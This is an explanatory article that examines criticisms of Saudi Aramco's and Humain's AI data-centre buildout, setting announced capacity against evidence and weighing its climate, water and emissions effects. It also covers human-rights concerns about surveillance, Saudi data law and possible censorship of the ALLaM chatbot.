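# Criticisms of Saudi Aramco's AI ventures and the Saudi state's AI computing buildout

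## What is being built, and how much of it exists

Saudi Aramco, Saudi Arabia's state-controlled oil and gas company, has paid for artificial intelligence (AI) data centres since 2024. It did so at first through its technology subsidiary, Aramco Digital, and since November 2026 has done so mainly as part-owner of Humain, the Saudi state's AI company. Humain's majority owner is the Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, which Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs.

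PIF launched Humain in May 2025. Semafor, which interviewed Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, that August, described the company as a merger of older state businesses, including Aramco Digital, which Amin had run, and the Saudi Company for AI, which PIF had created in 2021. Humain develops an Arabic language model and plans to invest in start-ups, but most of its announcements concern compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. Aramco's earlier partner was Groq, a Californian chip company unrelated to Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI. Groq designed its chip, the Language Processing Unit (LPU), for inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests.

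Data centres need a lot of electricity and land, and both are cheap in Saudi Arabia. Selling computing to foreign AI companies would bring in income beyond oil. Aramco also expects to use Humain's machines in its own operations.

On 1 November 2026, Aramco took 49% of Humain and PIF kept 51%. This closed an agreement that dates from October 2025, according to Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026). Aramco committed to contribute about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026, plus "AI, compute, and digital assets" that the owners neither listed nor valued, according to their press release, reproduced in Abdel Azim's *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (2026). The cash goes to Humain itself, which can spend it on building.

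Critics say that the announced scale is unreliable and that the buildout serves fossil-fuel interests, could strengthen surveillance and repression, and puts advanced AI within reach of an autocratic state. The first criticism affects the others because the harm the computing could do depends partly on how much of it exists.

The industry measures a data centre's size by the electrical power it can supply to its equipment, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, 1,000 MW). In Saudi announcements, "100 MW" can mean capacity that is proposed in a memorandum, financed by a signed loan, under construction or already running. Much of the dispute comes from treating these stages as the same.

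### The Groq centre in Dammam

The oldest project, which is also the easiest to check, dates from March 2024, when Aramco Digital and Groq signed a memorandum of understanding at Leap, a technology fair in Riyadh. That September Groq (2024) announced "progress" on what it called the world's largest inferencing data centre. The announcement did not compare the site with any other inference centre, so the claim was hard to test even then. Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, said in an interview in The Star's *Chip startup Groq backs Saudi AI ambitions* that the centre would start with 19,000 LPUs, be running by the end of the year and perhaps grow to 200,000 LPUs. He said Aramco would cover the cost, which he put "in the order of nine figures".

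Reports of the planned data center gave different targets for its output, which is measured in tokens, the words or pieces of words that AI models read and write. Saudi Gazette's *Aramco Digital, Groq Partner to build world's largest AI Inferencing Data Center* gives a target of 5.28 million tokens a second by the end of 2024 and 53 million in 2025, or about 456 billion and 4.6 trillion a day. Groq's own text gives "billions" a day by the end of 2024 and "hundreds of billions" a day in 2025, so its 2025 target is about the size of Saudi Gazette's 2024 figure.

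The first batch of hardware arrived more or less on time. Groq says it brought a cluster in Dammam online in eight days in December 2024. At Leap in February 2025, Ross announced that the site was live on 19,000 LPUs, as Middle East AI News reported in *Groq opens EMEA's largest AI compute centre in Saudi Arabia* (2025). By then the claim had narrowed from the world's largest centre to the largest in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, or simply "the region's largest". In August 2025, Semafor noted that Humain and Groq were again calling the site the world's largest.

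A new, larger figure came with the opening. Groq's *Saudi Arabia Announces $1.5 Billion Expansion to Fuel AI-powered Economy* (2025) presents $1.5 billion as a commitment that Groq had secured from the kingdom, while Middle East AI News described the same sum as combined investment by Aramco and Groq. Groq receives the money in the first account but supplies part of it in the second. Ross also promised at least 25 million tokens a second by the end of March 2025.

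Five months later Groq reportedly cut its 2025 revenue forecast from $2 billion to $500 million. TrendForce's *Groq Cuts 2025 Revenue Projection by USD 1.5B* (2025) relays two explanations from other outlets. One, from unnamed industry sources, is that the Saudi contract had probably been delayed. The other is that Saudi Arabia had begun importing Nvidia and AMD chips, which competed with Groq's for space in the region's data centres. The $1.5 billion cut equals the Saudi commitment, which suggests a link, but the evidence is second-hand, and Groq may never have expected to book the whole commitment in a single year.

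In December 2025 Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, paid roughly $20 billion to license Groq's technology and hired Ross and several of his engineers, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Groq Valuation Halves to $3.5bn in $350m Funding Round* (2026). MENA TECH reported that the licence is non-exclusive and that Groq kept its cloud service. But Groq has since stopped developing its own chips and now mainly operates Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), the usual kind of AI chip, according to 中财网's Chinese financial news report *Groq获3.5亿美元融资转型AI云服务 估值35亿* (2026). Any growth towards 200,000 LPUs in Dammam would now depend largely on Nvidia, which sells the successor to Groq's chip.

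Neither Groq nor its Saudi partners have published Dammam's current load or chip count, but two figures for Groq as a whole set rough limits. According to 中财网, Groq's entire network drew on 54 MW across 13 data centres in August 2026, so Dammam's share must be smaller, probably much smaller. CBINEWS's *推理芯片初创公司Groq融资6.5亿美元，加速云平台扩张* (2026) puts traffic across the whole platform at several trillion tokens a week in June 2026. At full load, the 5.28 million tokens a second promised for Dammam alone by the end of 2024 would come to 3.2 trillion a week, and the 53 million promised for 2025 would come to 32 trillion. This makes the 2025 figure hard to believe, though it doesn't prove that Groq missed its target, because traffic is lower than capacity.

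### Humain's targets and what has followed

Humain first planned to have 50 MW running by the end of 2025 and to add 50 MW each quarter after that, which would have brought the total to 200 MW by the end of September 2026. In August 2025 Amin told Bloomberg that sites in Riyadh and Dammam would open in the second quarter of 2026. Capacity's *How Humain plans to use US chips* (2025) puts the initial capacity of the two sites at up to 100 MW combined, while RCR Wireless' *Humain to launch DCs with US chips in early 2026* reports up to 100 MW at each site, based on the same interview. The long-range goals were 1.9 GW by 2030 and about 6 GW by 2034. Humain was still using the 1.9 GW figure in September 2026, but by the time the Aramco deal closed on 1 November it had risen to 3 GW, and the owners did not explain the increase.

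| Target | Due | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 MW, then 50 MW more each quarter | From the end of 2025 | No published total; Humain plans about 35 MW for its Nvidia-based cloud by mid-2027 |
| Riyadh and Dammam sites, up to 100 MW each | Second quarter of 2026 | Openings unconfirmed; a 100 MW Riyadh centre was out to tender in October 2026 |
| 1.9 GW, later 3 GW | 2030 | 100 MW under construction at Oxagon for 2028; loans signed for 25 MW of chips and 1 GW of grid connections |
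| About 6 GW | 2034 | Early contractor work on a 6 GW campus |

Apart from the Groq machines, the clearest example of computing already in service is a cloud service on Nvidia chips that Humain launched around the start of September 2026. The Saudi Ministry of Commerce was among its first customers. Humain says more than 90% of the cluster's capacity is in use but has not published the cluster's size. Middle East AI News, which is generally friendly to the company, called current capacity "a far cry" from the targets.

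Humain and the developer DataVolt have broken ground at Oxagon, the industrial zone of the Neom development on the Red Sea. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reports that Neom and DataVolt agreed in February 2025 on a first phase of 1.5 GW, running by 2028. The current plan for 2028 is 100 MW, less than a tenth of that capacity. The 100 MW is part of a 360 MW phase, and 1.5 GW is now the planned size of the finished campus.

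In October, Humain was still seeking a builder for a 100 MW data centre in Riyadh that could later double in capacity, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026). This may not be the Riyadh site that Amin had promised for the spring, but if it is, it was already months overdue.

Humain has a contract worth more than SAR 8.77 billion (about $2.3 billion) with Al Moammar Information Systems, a Saudi contractor, for a 250 MW data center project. In September, Humain was still seeking $2.5 billion from outside investors for a fund that would help pay for the project, according to 钛媒体's *沙特人工智能企业Humain寻求设立25亿美元数据中心基金*.

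In November, the state's National Infrastructure Fund followed with two loans worth up to $667 million together. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), up to $293 million is for chips for about 25 MW, and up to $373 million is for substations, transmission lines and grid connections that could one day serve 1 GW. The chips would use about one-fortieth of that capacity. Neither the fund nor Humain has disclosed how much Humain has drawn.

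There is a decent case for putting the grid connection first, since substations take a long time to build and a data centre can't run its chips without power. But the money spent on the connection will sit idle if no customers come, and the grid loan is not evidence that they will.

The largest figures are for plans and memoranda. In May 2025 Nvidia announced plans for up to 500 MW of capacity in Saudi Arabia over five years, starting with 18,000 chips. By November the plan was for up to 600,000 chips over three years, split between Saudi Arabia and the United States, according to Middle East AI News (*HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA*). AMD has a $10 billion deal for another 500 MW, according to Fortune (2025), and Nexithon Technologies lists a joint venture with AMD and Cisco that aims for up to 1 GW by 2030. The 6 GW campus is at an even earlier stage. MEED's *Contractor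 wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026) describes the work as early contractor involvement, in which a builder joins before the design is final.

Adding these deals together may overstate the total, because a chip deal and a building deal may cover the same megawatts, and newer deals may replace older ones. The latest Nvidia plan, from October 2026, is for up to 84 MW, of which 70 MW was still subject to final agreements. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) notes that Humain left open whether this capacity counts towards the earlier targets or adds to them.

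Saudi data centre capacity grew from 68 MW in 2021 to 467 MW in the first quarter of 2026, according to an official statistic cited in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026). That total covers every data centre in the country, including those that do ordinary storage, banking and telecoms work, and does not separate out Humain's share or the share that runs AI. It is still useful for judging pace. The whole Saudi industry added about 400 MW over those years. Even if Humain had 100 MW running today, it would need to add more than 700 MW a year to reach 3 GW by the end of 2030.

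### What a gigawatt requires

The October plan gives enough detail to convert megawatts into chips. Humain estimates 84 MW for about 27,000 GPUs:

84,000 kW ÷ 27,000 chips ≈ 3.1 kW per chip

The result covers each chip's share of the power for the whole installation, including servers and networking. At that rate, 3 GW would supply about 960,000 chips.

Humain needs a US export licence to buy advanced American chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips for the company, according to vision2030.pages.dev, a minor site. That figure is consistent with Fortune's report of "tens of thousands" for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Running 35,000 of these chips would use about 110 MW, less than 4% of the 2030 target.

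Power use per chip depends on the type of chip. The plan's first phase uses 14 MW for 6,000 current-generation chips, or 2.3 kW each, and its second uses 70 MW for 21,000 next-generation chips, or 3.3 kW each. At those rates, 3 GW would power roughly 900,000 to 1.3 million chips, while the licensed 35,000 would need 80 to 120 MW, at most about 4% of that capacity.

The November chip loan comes to about $11.7 million per megawatt, and MEED's estimate of $1 billion to build the 100 MW Riyadh centre comes to $10 million per megawatt. At these combined rates, 3 GW would cost roughly $65 billion. This estimate is crude, since prices will change and some tenants may bring their own chips, but Aramco's $2.6 billion in cash would cover only about 4% of it. Hancock reports that PIF wants its companies to draw less on the state, which helps explain why Humain is preparing to sell shares to the public.

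### Humain's answer

Humain's main reply is that demand exceeds supply. Amin told Semafor in August 2025 that the company had sold all the capacity at its existing data centres and those under construction, and that only about 1% of its customers for AI processing were in Saudi Arabia. Since then, Nebius, an AI cloud company, has signed a framework agreement to take up to 50 MW at Oxagon, starting in late 2027, and an unnamed US customer is due to take 50 MW of the new Nvidia capacity in June 2027. Humain told Bloomberg in September 2026 that it was on schedule despite the war between the United States and Iran.

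This deserves some weight because Humain was 16 months old at the time, Dammam got its first 19,000 chips roughly when Groq had said it would, and Middle East AI News notes that every Humain cluster so far has opened with large customers already in place. Humain therefore doesn't seem to have a problem with idle machines at present, which answers a common worry that Saudi Arabia could repeat China's data centre boom, where nearly 80% of computing power goes unused. Semafor attributes that worry to the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson.

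The reply is weaker as a defence of the targets. Humain had not disclosed its existing capacity when Amin said that it had sold out, so he could have meant 20 MW or 200 MW. Full use of a small cluster is weak evidence of demand for 3 GW. Nexithon Technologies points out that Humain can also use a campus to run its own models, and that nobody outside the company knows whether it charges itself market prices. A goal set for 2030 can be called "on track" until 2030, so the promises that have already come due are a better test, and Humain has not shown that it met the one for the second quarter of 2026.

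The two sides disagree less about what exists today than about whether signed deals, land and grid connections are good predictors of running machines. A few disclosures would largely settle this. The most direct would be the electricity that reaches the computing equipment at each site each month (the metered load), together with the number and type of chips installed. Humain must already have both figures. Drawdowns on the November loans would show whether it is spending the money, and a split of revenue between outside customers, the Saudi state and Humain itself would show who is using the machines.

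Audited accounts would also help, and Kurt Davis Jr of the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal told Hancock that a listing would bring them. But Amin aims to list Humain in Riyadh and New York in 2029, when most of the construction should be finished or clearly late. Aramco is already listed, and its accounts may help sooner. Its results for 2026 should put a value on its Humain stake, though they need not include the number of megawatts built.

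## Oil, gas and the climate

Aramco's stake in Humain ties the computing buildout to a company that produced oil and gas equivalent to 12.9 million barrels of oil a day in 2025. Critics raise three objections. First, AI may help Aramco produce oil and gas more cheaply, so that the world burns more of both. Second, data centres may give Aramco a new market for gas. Third, the centres cause emissions and may need scarce water for cooling.

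These effects differ greatly in size. Powering one gigawatt of data centres from the Saudi grid would emit about 5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide (CO2) a year, while burning the fuel Aramco sells emits about 1.7 billion tonnes. A 0.3% change in Aramco's output would therefore change emissions by about as much as the data centres would add.

### How Aramco uses AI

Modern oil wells often run sideways through a thin layer of oil-bearing rock. Aramco uses an AI model to adjust the drill's path during drilling so that more of the well stays inside that layer. According to Aramco's *Annual Report 2025*, the model has increased contact between wells and reservoirs by about 10% and cut average drilling time per well by two days. Another program estimates rock properties that engineers would otherwise measure with instruments in the hole, which makes some pilot holes unnecessary. Aramco also uses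 AI to simulate reservoirs, which helps engineers decide where to drill.

Machine-learning models scan readings from more than 10,000 sensors at complex sites, according to the trade magazine OGN. They flag unusual readings so that staff can service a valve or compressor when its condition worsens rather than on a fixed schedule. Fortune (2024) reported that language models had cut the time needed to prepare well audits from weeks to a day or less.

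Aramco measures the value of all its technology as Technology Realized Value (TRV), which has reached $11.3 billion since 2023, according to the press release *Aramco announces fourth quarter and full year 2025 results*, published by Zawya. TRV is the capital or operating costs that Aramco's own technologies save, plus the revenue they add, compared with a baseline without them. Aramco says a third party verifies TRV.

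Only about half of the $11.3 billion total for 2023 to 2025 comes from AI. Aramco attributes $2.6 billion of the $5.3 billion for 2025 to AI, and its *Building the AI future* attributes $1.8 billion of the $4.0 billion for 2024. Amin Nasser, Aramco's chief executive, said at Davos in 2026 that AI accounted for more than half of the $6 billion for 2023 and 2024 combined, according to OGN's *Aramco reports $6bn in AI driven technology realised value*, although the article's headline credits AI with all of it. Based on these figures, AI accounts for between $5.6 billion and $6.4 billion of the total.

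Aramco also defines AI loosely. Its list of AI tools includes a refinery planning model that uses linear programming, a mathematical method from the 1940s. A bigger problem for the climate debate is that TRV is measured in dollars, so it doesn't distinguish savings on repairs from revenue from extra oil.

### Cheaper barrels or more barrels

Lower costs can make it profitable to drill deposits that companies would otherwise leave in the ground. The extra supply then lowers prices, which encourages people to burn more fuel. The environmental group Stand.earth has campaigned against technology companies' part in this, including in *Microsoft's Application of AI to Accelerate Oil & Gas Expansion* (2024). The campaign targets Microsoft and the oil industry in general, but it is relevant to Aramco because the company signed a non-binding memorandum with Microsoft in 2026 to explore industrial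 AI on Microsoft's cloud.

The argument is weaker for Saudi crude than for oil that is expensive to produce. A barrel cost Aramco less than $4 to produce, according to Fortune (2024), and Aramco's crude sold for an average of $69 in 2025. Even if all of the $2.6 billion from AI that year had been savings on production, it would have come to only about 55 cents per barrel of oil equivalent. That adds to profit but is unlikely to change whether a Saudi barrel is worth pumping.

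The Saudi government also caps crude production, and Aramco has spare capacity, so cost doesn't currently limit its output. Aramco can sustain 12.0 million barrels a day but produced 10.7 million in 2025, including liquids other than crude.

Over decades the effect could be larger. Better-placed wells may recover oil that would otherwise stay underground, and lower costs would help Aramco keep selling if demand and prices fall. The government can also raise its ceiling. Ahmad Al Khowaiter, Aramco's technology chief, told Fortune that AI would give "certain companies a huge advantage over others". If Aramco uses that advantage to take customers from rivals, world consumption will rise by less than Aramco's sales.

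Gas is harder for Aramco to defend on these grounds. By 2030, the company plans to raise its capacity to produce gas for sale to about 80% above its 2021 production. In 2025 it began production at Jafurah, an unconventional gas field. Such fields usually need many wells and hydraulic fracturing, so drilling costs have a greater effect on how much gas is worth extracting.

The two sides therefore differ on whether AI changes how much oil and gas Aramco produces, and Aramco probably has the data to test this. To calculate TRV, it must already estimate what would have happened without each technology. It could report the value from extra volume separately from the value from lower costs. Comparing recovery rates and drilling plans at fields that adopted the tools early with those at fields that adopted them late would give better evidence. If AI had saved money without changing recovery rates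 or drilling plans, the objection would be much weaker.

### Emissions per barrel

Aramco responds that AI makes production cleaner. In Aramco's *Sustainability Report 2025*, Nasser writes that AI tools help limit methane emissions and reduce fuel use in drilling. The company aims to reach net-zero emissions by 2050 from its wholly owned operations and the energy they buy. It also plans to cut the emissions from producing each barrel to 7.7 kg of CO2 equivalent by 2035.

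These targets leave out scope 3 emissions, which for an oil company come mostly from customers burning its fuel. According to Argus Media's *Oil emissions progress slows ahead of Cop 29* (2024), the Gulf's large state oil companies have avoided commitments on scope 3, even though it makes up the overwhelming majority of the industry's emissions.

Even the operational emissions that Aramco's targets cover grew from 68.5 million tonnes in 2024 to 72.0 million in 2025, and emissions per barrel rose from 9.7 kg to 10.0 kg, according to its *Climate change and the energy transition*. Aramco expanded its AI computing capacity tenfold in the same year. The higher emissions don't show that AI failed to save energy, since Aramco attributes them mainly to higher production and a larger share of gas, which takes more energy to produce than oil. Aramco says its energy use would have grown by 8% instead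 of 4.4% without its efficiency measures, though many of those do not involve AI.

Some of the reported emissions savings come from better measurement. At the Uthmaniyah gas plant, Aramco used a camera with AI software to check two flares, which burn off waste gas. The flares burned 99.5% of the gas, compared with an industry average of 98%, so the unburned share was 0.5% rather than 2%. Aramco describes this as a 75% reduction in methane emissions, but the flares may not have changed.

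A cut in emissions per barrel also can't answer an objection about total barrels, because production accounts for so little of each barrel's emissions. The think tank InfluenceMap attributed 1.79 billion tonnes of CO2 to Aramco for 2024, as Macao News (2026) reported. As InfluenceMap's *The Carbon Majors Database* explains, its method counts both a producer's operations and the burning of what it sells. Dividing by Aramco's output that year gives a rough figure for each barrel of oil equivalent:

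1.79 billion tonnes ÷ 4.54 billion barrels ≈ 394 kg per barrel

Cutting the 10.0 kg to the 2035 target of 7.7 kg would save 2.3 kg, or about 0.6% of that. An increase in output of just over 0.6% would cancel the saving, and Aramco's output grew by about 4% in 2025. Aramco could fairly answer that some of its extra barrels replace oil from elsewhere that takes more energy to produce. That would reduce the harm, but world emissions would still rise unless almost all of the extra barrels replaced other oil.

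### A new market for gas

Critics can cite Aramco's own words to show that it sees AI as a source of demand. When the company announced its plan to invest in Humain, Nasser said Aramco was "well-positioned to capture opportunities from rising energy demand linked to AI growth", according to Arab News' *Aramco agrees to take minority stake in PIF-backed AI firm Humain* (2025). He added that it would use advanced technologies to improve efficiency and reduce emissions.

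Saudi data centres would use a small share of Aramco's gas. If a power station turns half of the energy in gas into electricity, 1 GW of constant demand needs about 0.16 billion cubic feet of gas a day. Humain's 3 GW target for 2030 would need about 0.48 billion cubic feet a day, roughly 4% of Aramco's 2025 gas production. The planned expansion of gas production is much larger, so data centres can explain only a small part of it.

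Aramco says the main purpose of its gas at home is to replace oil in power stations. Gas emits less CO2 than oil for the same electricity, so the switch lowers Saudi emissions. But Aramco also says the switch preserves "higher-value liquids for export", and if other countries burn that oil, much of the reduction is lost.

New data centres would compete for gas with the power sector's switch away from liquid fuels. According to KAPSARC, a Saudi energy research centre, the sector's use of liquid fuels was due to fall from 845,000 barrels of oil equivalent a day in 2024 to 747,000 by the end of 2025. The gas needed to power 3 GW of data centres is equivalent to about 90,000 barrels a day, nearly as much as the expected fall.

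Climate Action Tracker's *Saudi Arabia*, an independent assessment of national climate policy, rates the country's use of gas for electricity as "Wrong direction". The rating applies to the whole power system rather than to Aramco or Humain. The power contracts for each site would show whether data centres are causing the state to build gas plants it would not otherwise have needed.

### Emissions from the data centres

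At full load, 1 GW of computing uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity a year. Saudi Arabia's official emission factor, which the Saudi university KFUPM cites in its emissions inventory for 2024, is 0.568 tonnes of CO2 per megawatt-hour (MWh):

1 GW × 8,760 hours = 8.76 million MWh

8.76 million MWh × 0.568 tonnes ≈ 5.0 million tonnes of CO2

The official factor dates from 2021. The data site Inzonex lists a higher factor of 0.692 tonnes, taken from the energy think tank Ember and Our World in Data. Using that factor, the result is 6.1 million tonnes.

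| Source of emissions | Million tonnes a year |
|---|---|
| 1 GW of data centres at full load | 5.0 to 6.1 |
| 3 GW, Humain's target for 2030 | 15 to 18 |
| Aramco's own operations, 2025 | 72.0 |
| Use of the fuel Aramco sold, 2024 | About 1,720 |

The last row is InfluenceMap's total minus Aramco's reported operational emissions. It is approximate because InfluenceMap and Aramco define the company's boundaries differently. On these figures, 1 GW would emit 7% to 8% as much as Aramco's operations but only about 0.3% as much as its customers.

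Data centres seldom run at full load all year, which would lower the result. Cooling would raise it, because stated capacity often covers only the computing equipment.

Five million tonnes is still about three times the savings that Aramco reports from its 138 energy-saving initiatives in 2025, which avoided 1.57 million tonnes. About 315 MW of data centres at full load would cancel out those savings. Aramco's net-zero goal would not cover the new emissions, because it applies only to operations that Aramco wholly owns, and PIF is Humain's majority owner.

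### The solar answer

Saudi planners point to solar power, and construction has sped up. In 2024, gas supplied 63% of Saudi electricity, oil 35%, and solar and wind 2%, according to the Center for Global Sustainability's *2035 NDC Assessment Saudi Arabia* (2026). Renewable plants generated a record 24.7 TWh in 2025, more than 5% of the total, the energy newsletter MEES reported. By the end of that year, the country had connected 12.3 GW of renewable capacity to its grid, according to SolarQuarter's *Saudi Energy reports record 2025 profit* (2026), up from less than 5 GW in 2024.

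The Saudi government aims to get 50% of the country's electricity from renewables by 2030. Even with no growth in demand, this would take about ten times as much renewable electricity as in 2025. Climate Action Tracker calls the target "increasingly infeasible" and assumes a share of 14%, based on International Energy Agency projections.

New solar projects may still supply enough power for the data centres. In 2025, Aramco and its partners arranged finance for 16.4 GW of solar and wind projects, which should start operating in 2027 and 2028. If solar panels average 30% of their maximum output, running Humain's target of 3 GW of computing constantly would require about 10 GW of panels. That is more than half of the new capacity, and would leave less to replace oil and gas elsewhere on the grid.

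Data centres also run at night. Supplying 3 GW for 12 hours takes 36 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of storage. Saudi Arabia had 8 GWh of grid batteries at the end of 2025 and another 14 GWh in development. Gas would probably cover much of the difference.

Double counting is another risk. Aramco plans to use its share of the renewable energy certificates from these projects to offset emissions from its own electricity use. Humain cannot then fairly claim the same megawatt-hours. A convincing claim to run on solar power would need new plants built for the data centres, certificates that nobody else uses, and hourly records showing that supply matches demand.

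### Cooling and water

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. Evaporating water removes this heat cheaply but takes about 1.5 litres per kilowatt-hour. Cooling 1 GW of computing entirely by evaporation would use about 13 million cubic metres of water a year. Much of Saudi Arabia's fresh water comes from desalination, which uses a lot of energy, so heavy water use would also add to emissions.

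Other designs need very little water. Some circulate a liquid in a closed loop and release the heat through dry coolers, which generally use more electricity in hot weather. Aramco's sustainability fund has invested in Ferveret, a start-up that immerses chips in a fluid and says its system uses no water and less energy than other methods. The investment shows that Aramco takes the problem seriously, but it isn't evidence of how Humain will cool its sites.

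The water objection therefore depends more on engineering choices than on the desert location. Oxagon is on the Red Sea, so it could also use seawater for cooling. Figures for the fresh water and cooling power each site uses per kilowatt-hour of computing would settle the question.

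## Human rights and surveillance

Saudi courts imprison people for what they write online, and rights groups fear that AI and local data centres will help the authorities find more of them. In 2021, before Humain existed, Amnesty International and 38 other groups and individuals called on Google to halt its plans for a cloud region (a set of data centres) in the kingdom, which it had agreed to establish with Aramco. In 2024 the digital rights group Access Now made the same demand of Amazon in *Bad for human rights and for business*.

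In June 2025, Americans for Democracy & Human Rights in Bahrain (ADHRB) argued in *US-Saudi AI Deal and the Dangers of AI Surveillance in Saudi Arabia* that Saudi Arabia should not get any advanced chips. A month later, the Gulf Centre for Human Rights warned in *In the "AI race" human rights should not be left behind* that Humain's language model could restrict debate online. When the French AI company Mistral announced a partnership with Humain in August 2026, the Human Rights Foundation (HRF) asked whether it would strengthen Saudi surveillance and censorship.

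These groups fear that the state will obtain data stored in the kingdom, use AI to search camera footage and posts more cheaply, and control what people can learn from chatbots. None of them documents a case in which Saudi authorities used Humain's or Aramco's computing for surveillance, and no such case appears to be public. They base their argument on what the state has done with other tools.

### The Saudi record

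Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026: Saudi Arabia* (2026) describes several people whom the authorities punished for speech. Police arrested Manahel al-Otaibi, a fitness instructor, in 2022 after she supported women's rights on social media and posted photos of herself without an abaya. She is still in prison. The authorities have also detained a British citizen, Ahmed al-Doush, over years-old social media activity. In June 2025, they executed the journalist Turki al-Jasser after a secret trial.

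Saudi authorities released at least 44 prisoners between December 2024 and February 2025, including some jailed for peaceful expression. But Human Rights Watch says released prisoners face travel bans and surveillance.

The Saudi state has made considerable efforts to get its critics' data. In 2022 a US jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. US prosecutors say that another employee, Ali Alzabarah, looked up data on thousands of accounts before he left for Saudi Arabia. SMEX, a Lebanese digital rights group, lists the Saudi activist Loujain al-Hathloul and the fiancée of the murdered journalist Jamal Khashoggi among the reported targets of Pegasus, spyware that reads the contents of a phone. NSO Group, which makes Pegasus, has denied any link to the murder.

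Neither method needed a Saudi data centre. The cases are good evidence that the state wants this data, but weaker evidence that Humain would increase the state's access to it.

### Data stored in the kingdom

The Saudi state needed a spy to get user data from Twitter's offices in San Francisco. If the same data were stored in Dammam, an official could order the operator to hand it over, and the user might never find out. Local staff who refused might be prosecuted.

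Google replied that an independent assessment had examined the human rights risks of a Saudi cloud region and that the company had dealt with the concerns. According to Amnesty, Google did not specify how. Google opened the region in 2023.

Access Now asked Amazon how it would protect data from unlawful government access. The group called Amazon's reply "brief, inadequate, and dismissive" but did not quote it. Amazon has since committed to invest more than $5 billion with Humain, according to Saudi Gazette.

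Humain has much less room than a foreign company to refuse a government order, because the state owns it through PIF and Aramco. Saudi Gazette reports that the crown prince chairs Humain's board, which also includes government ministers. A foreign company can also ask its home government for help or leave the country.

### What Saudi data law covers

Saudi Arabia's *Personal Data Protection Law* covers automated processing, so it applies to AI systems that use personal data. ADHRB's claim that the country has passed no law or regulation that limits the use of AI and has issued only "unenforceable guidelines" is therefore wrong as stated. The law became fully enforceable in September 2024, according to PwC's *Kingdom of Saudi Arabia Personal Data Protection Law Series*. Companies must assess the risks of their products and report data breaches, and they face fines of up to SAR 5 million (about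 $1.3 million).

Humain says its chatbot fully complies with Saudi data protection law, according to Arab Times' *Saudi-backed Humain rolls out Arabic-focused AI platform*. The law applies to state bodies but exempts them from the rules that would matter most for surveillance.

| General rule | Position of state bodies |
|---|---|
| Processing personal data requires consent (Article 5) | They need no consent for security or court purposes (Article 6) |
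| Organisations must collect data directly from the person and keep to the original purpose (Article 10) | They may depart from both for security or the public interest (Article 10) |
| Organisations may disclose data only in listed cases, such as with consent (Article 15) | A request from a state body for security or the public interest is one of the listed cases (Article 15) |
| People may see the data that an organisation holds on them (Article 4) | They may limit this right for security (Article 9) |
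| Violators face fines (Article 36) | The fines seem to apply to private persons; state bodies discipline their own staff (Article 39) |

The law does not define "security purposes" or require a court order for them, though other Saudi rules may. It classes political beliefs and biometric data as sensitive. A company cannot cite its own "legitimate interest" to process sensitive data without consent, but the security exemption does not exclude sensitive data.

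Article 16 of Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law (PDPL) forbids disclosures that would endanger someone's safety or affect an accused person's right to a fair trial, but it doesn't cover disclosures that a state body requests for security. The *PDPL Implementing Regulation* (2023) also doesn't require a state body to tell people when it obtains their data from a third party for security purposes.

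The law's main regulator is the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), according to the law firm CMS. Mondaq's *Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law* notes that SDAIA reports directly to the prime minister. Mohammed bin Salman holds that post, so SDAIA answers to the chairman of a company it regulates. SDAIA also publishes AI ethics principles that cover privacy and accountability, but these are voluntary, so ADHRB's description fits them better than it fits the law.

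European data law, like the Saudi law, leaves national security outside its scope, but Europeans can challenge surveillance in independent courts. The Saudi law lets people sue for compensation, but Human Rights Watch says the country's courts routinely rely on confessions tainted by torture. ADHRB is therefore right that the rules do little to protect people from the state, although it is wrong to call Saudi AI unregulated.

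The law applies to all processing of personal data in the kingdom, including data about foreigners. Most of Humain's customers are foreign, so many of the people whose data passes through its machines may live abroad.

### Searching faces and posts

Facial recognition software turns an image of a face into a set of numbers and looks for the closest match in a database. ADHRB fears that the authorities will use it to identify people in camera footage and in photos on social media. A language model could similarly scan the text of posts for criticism, so that officials would have to check only the posts it flagged.

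AI surveillance in Saudi Arabia has little public documentation. In *Saudi Arabia has big AI ambitions*, which The African Mirror republished in 2025, the computing academic Niusha Shafiabady writes that the kingdom already uses AI and other digital technologies to monitor citizens. But her example is the reported use of spyware on Khashoggi's relatives, which does not depend on AI. The article also mentions plans to digitally track residents of The Line, a planned city at Neom. SMEX's clearest example of AI surveillance in the Gulf is in Dubai, where a police programme that uses facial recognition had reached 300,000 cameras by 2023.

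Reading posts would take surprisingly little computing. Suppose that each of the roughly 35 million people in Saudi Arabia wrote ten posts a day of 50 tokens each:

35 million × 10 × 50 = 17.5 billion tokens a day

Reading every post once would use about 4% of the 456 billion tokens a day that Groq initially planned to process in Dammam. Video would need far more computing, but for text the main limit is access to people's messages rather than the number of chips.

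The Saudi state could run a freely available model on a small cluster of its own, which weakens the claim that mass surveillance would depend on Humain's gigawatts of computing capacity. Delays to the buildout would therefore give Saudi critics little protection.

### ALLaM and censorship

SDAIA began developing ALLaM, the Arabic language model behind Humain's chatbot, Humain Chat. Bloomberg suggested that the chatbot may therefore comply with government requests to censor information, according to Gizmodo's *Saudi AI Firm Launches Halal Chatbot*. A developer can censor a chatbot by removing material from the training data, training the model to refuse certain questions or filtering its answers. The user sees only a refusal or an incomplete answer, and can't tell why. The Gulf Centre for Human Rights says language models can also write smear campaigns.

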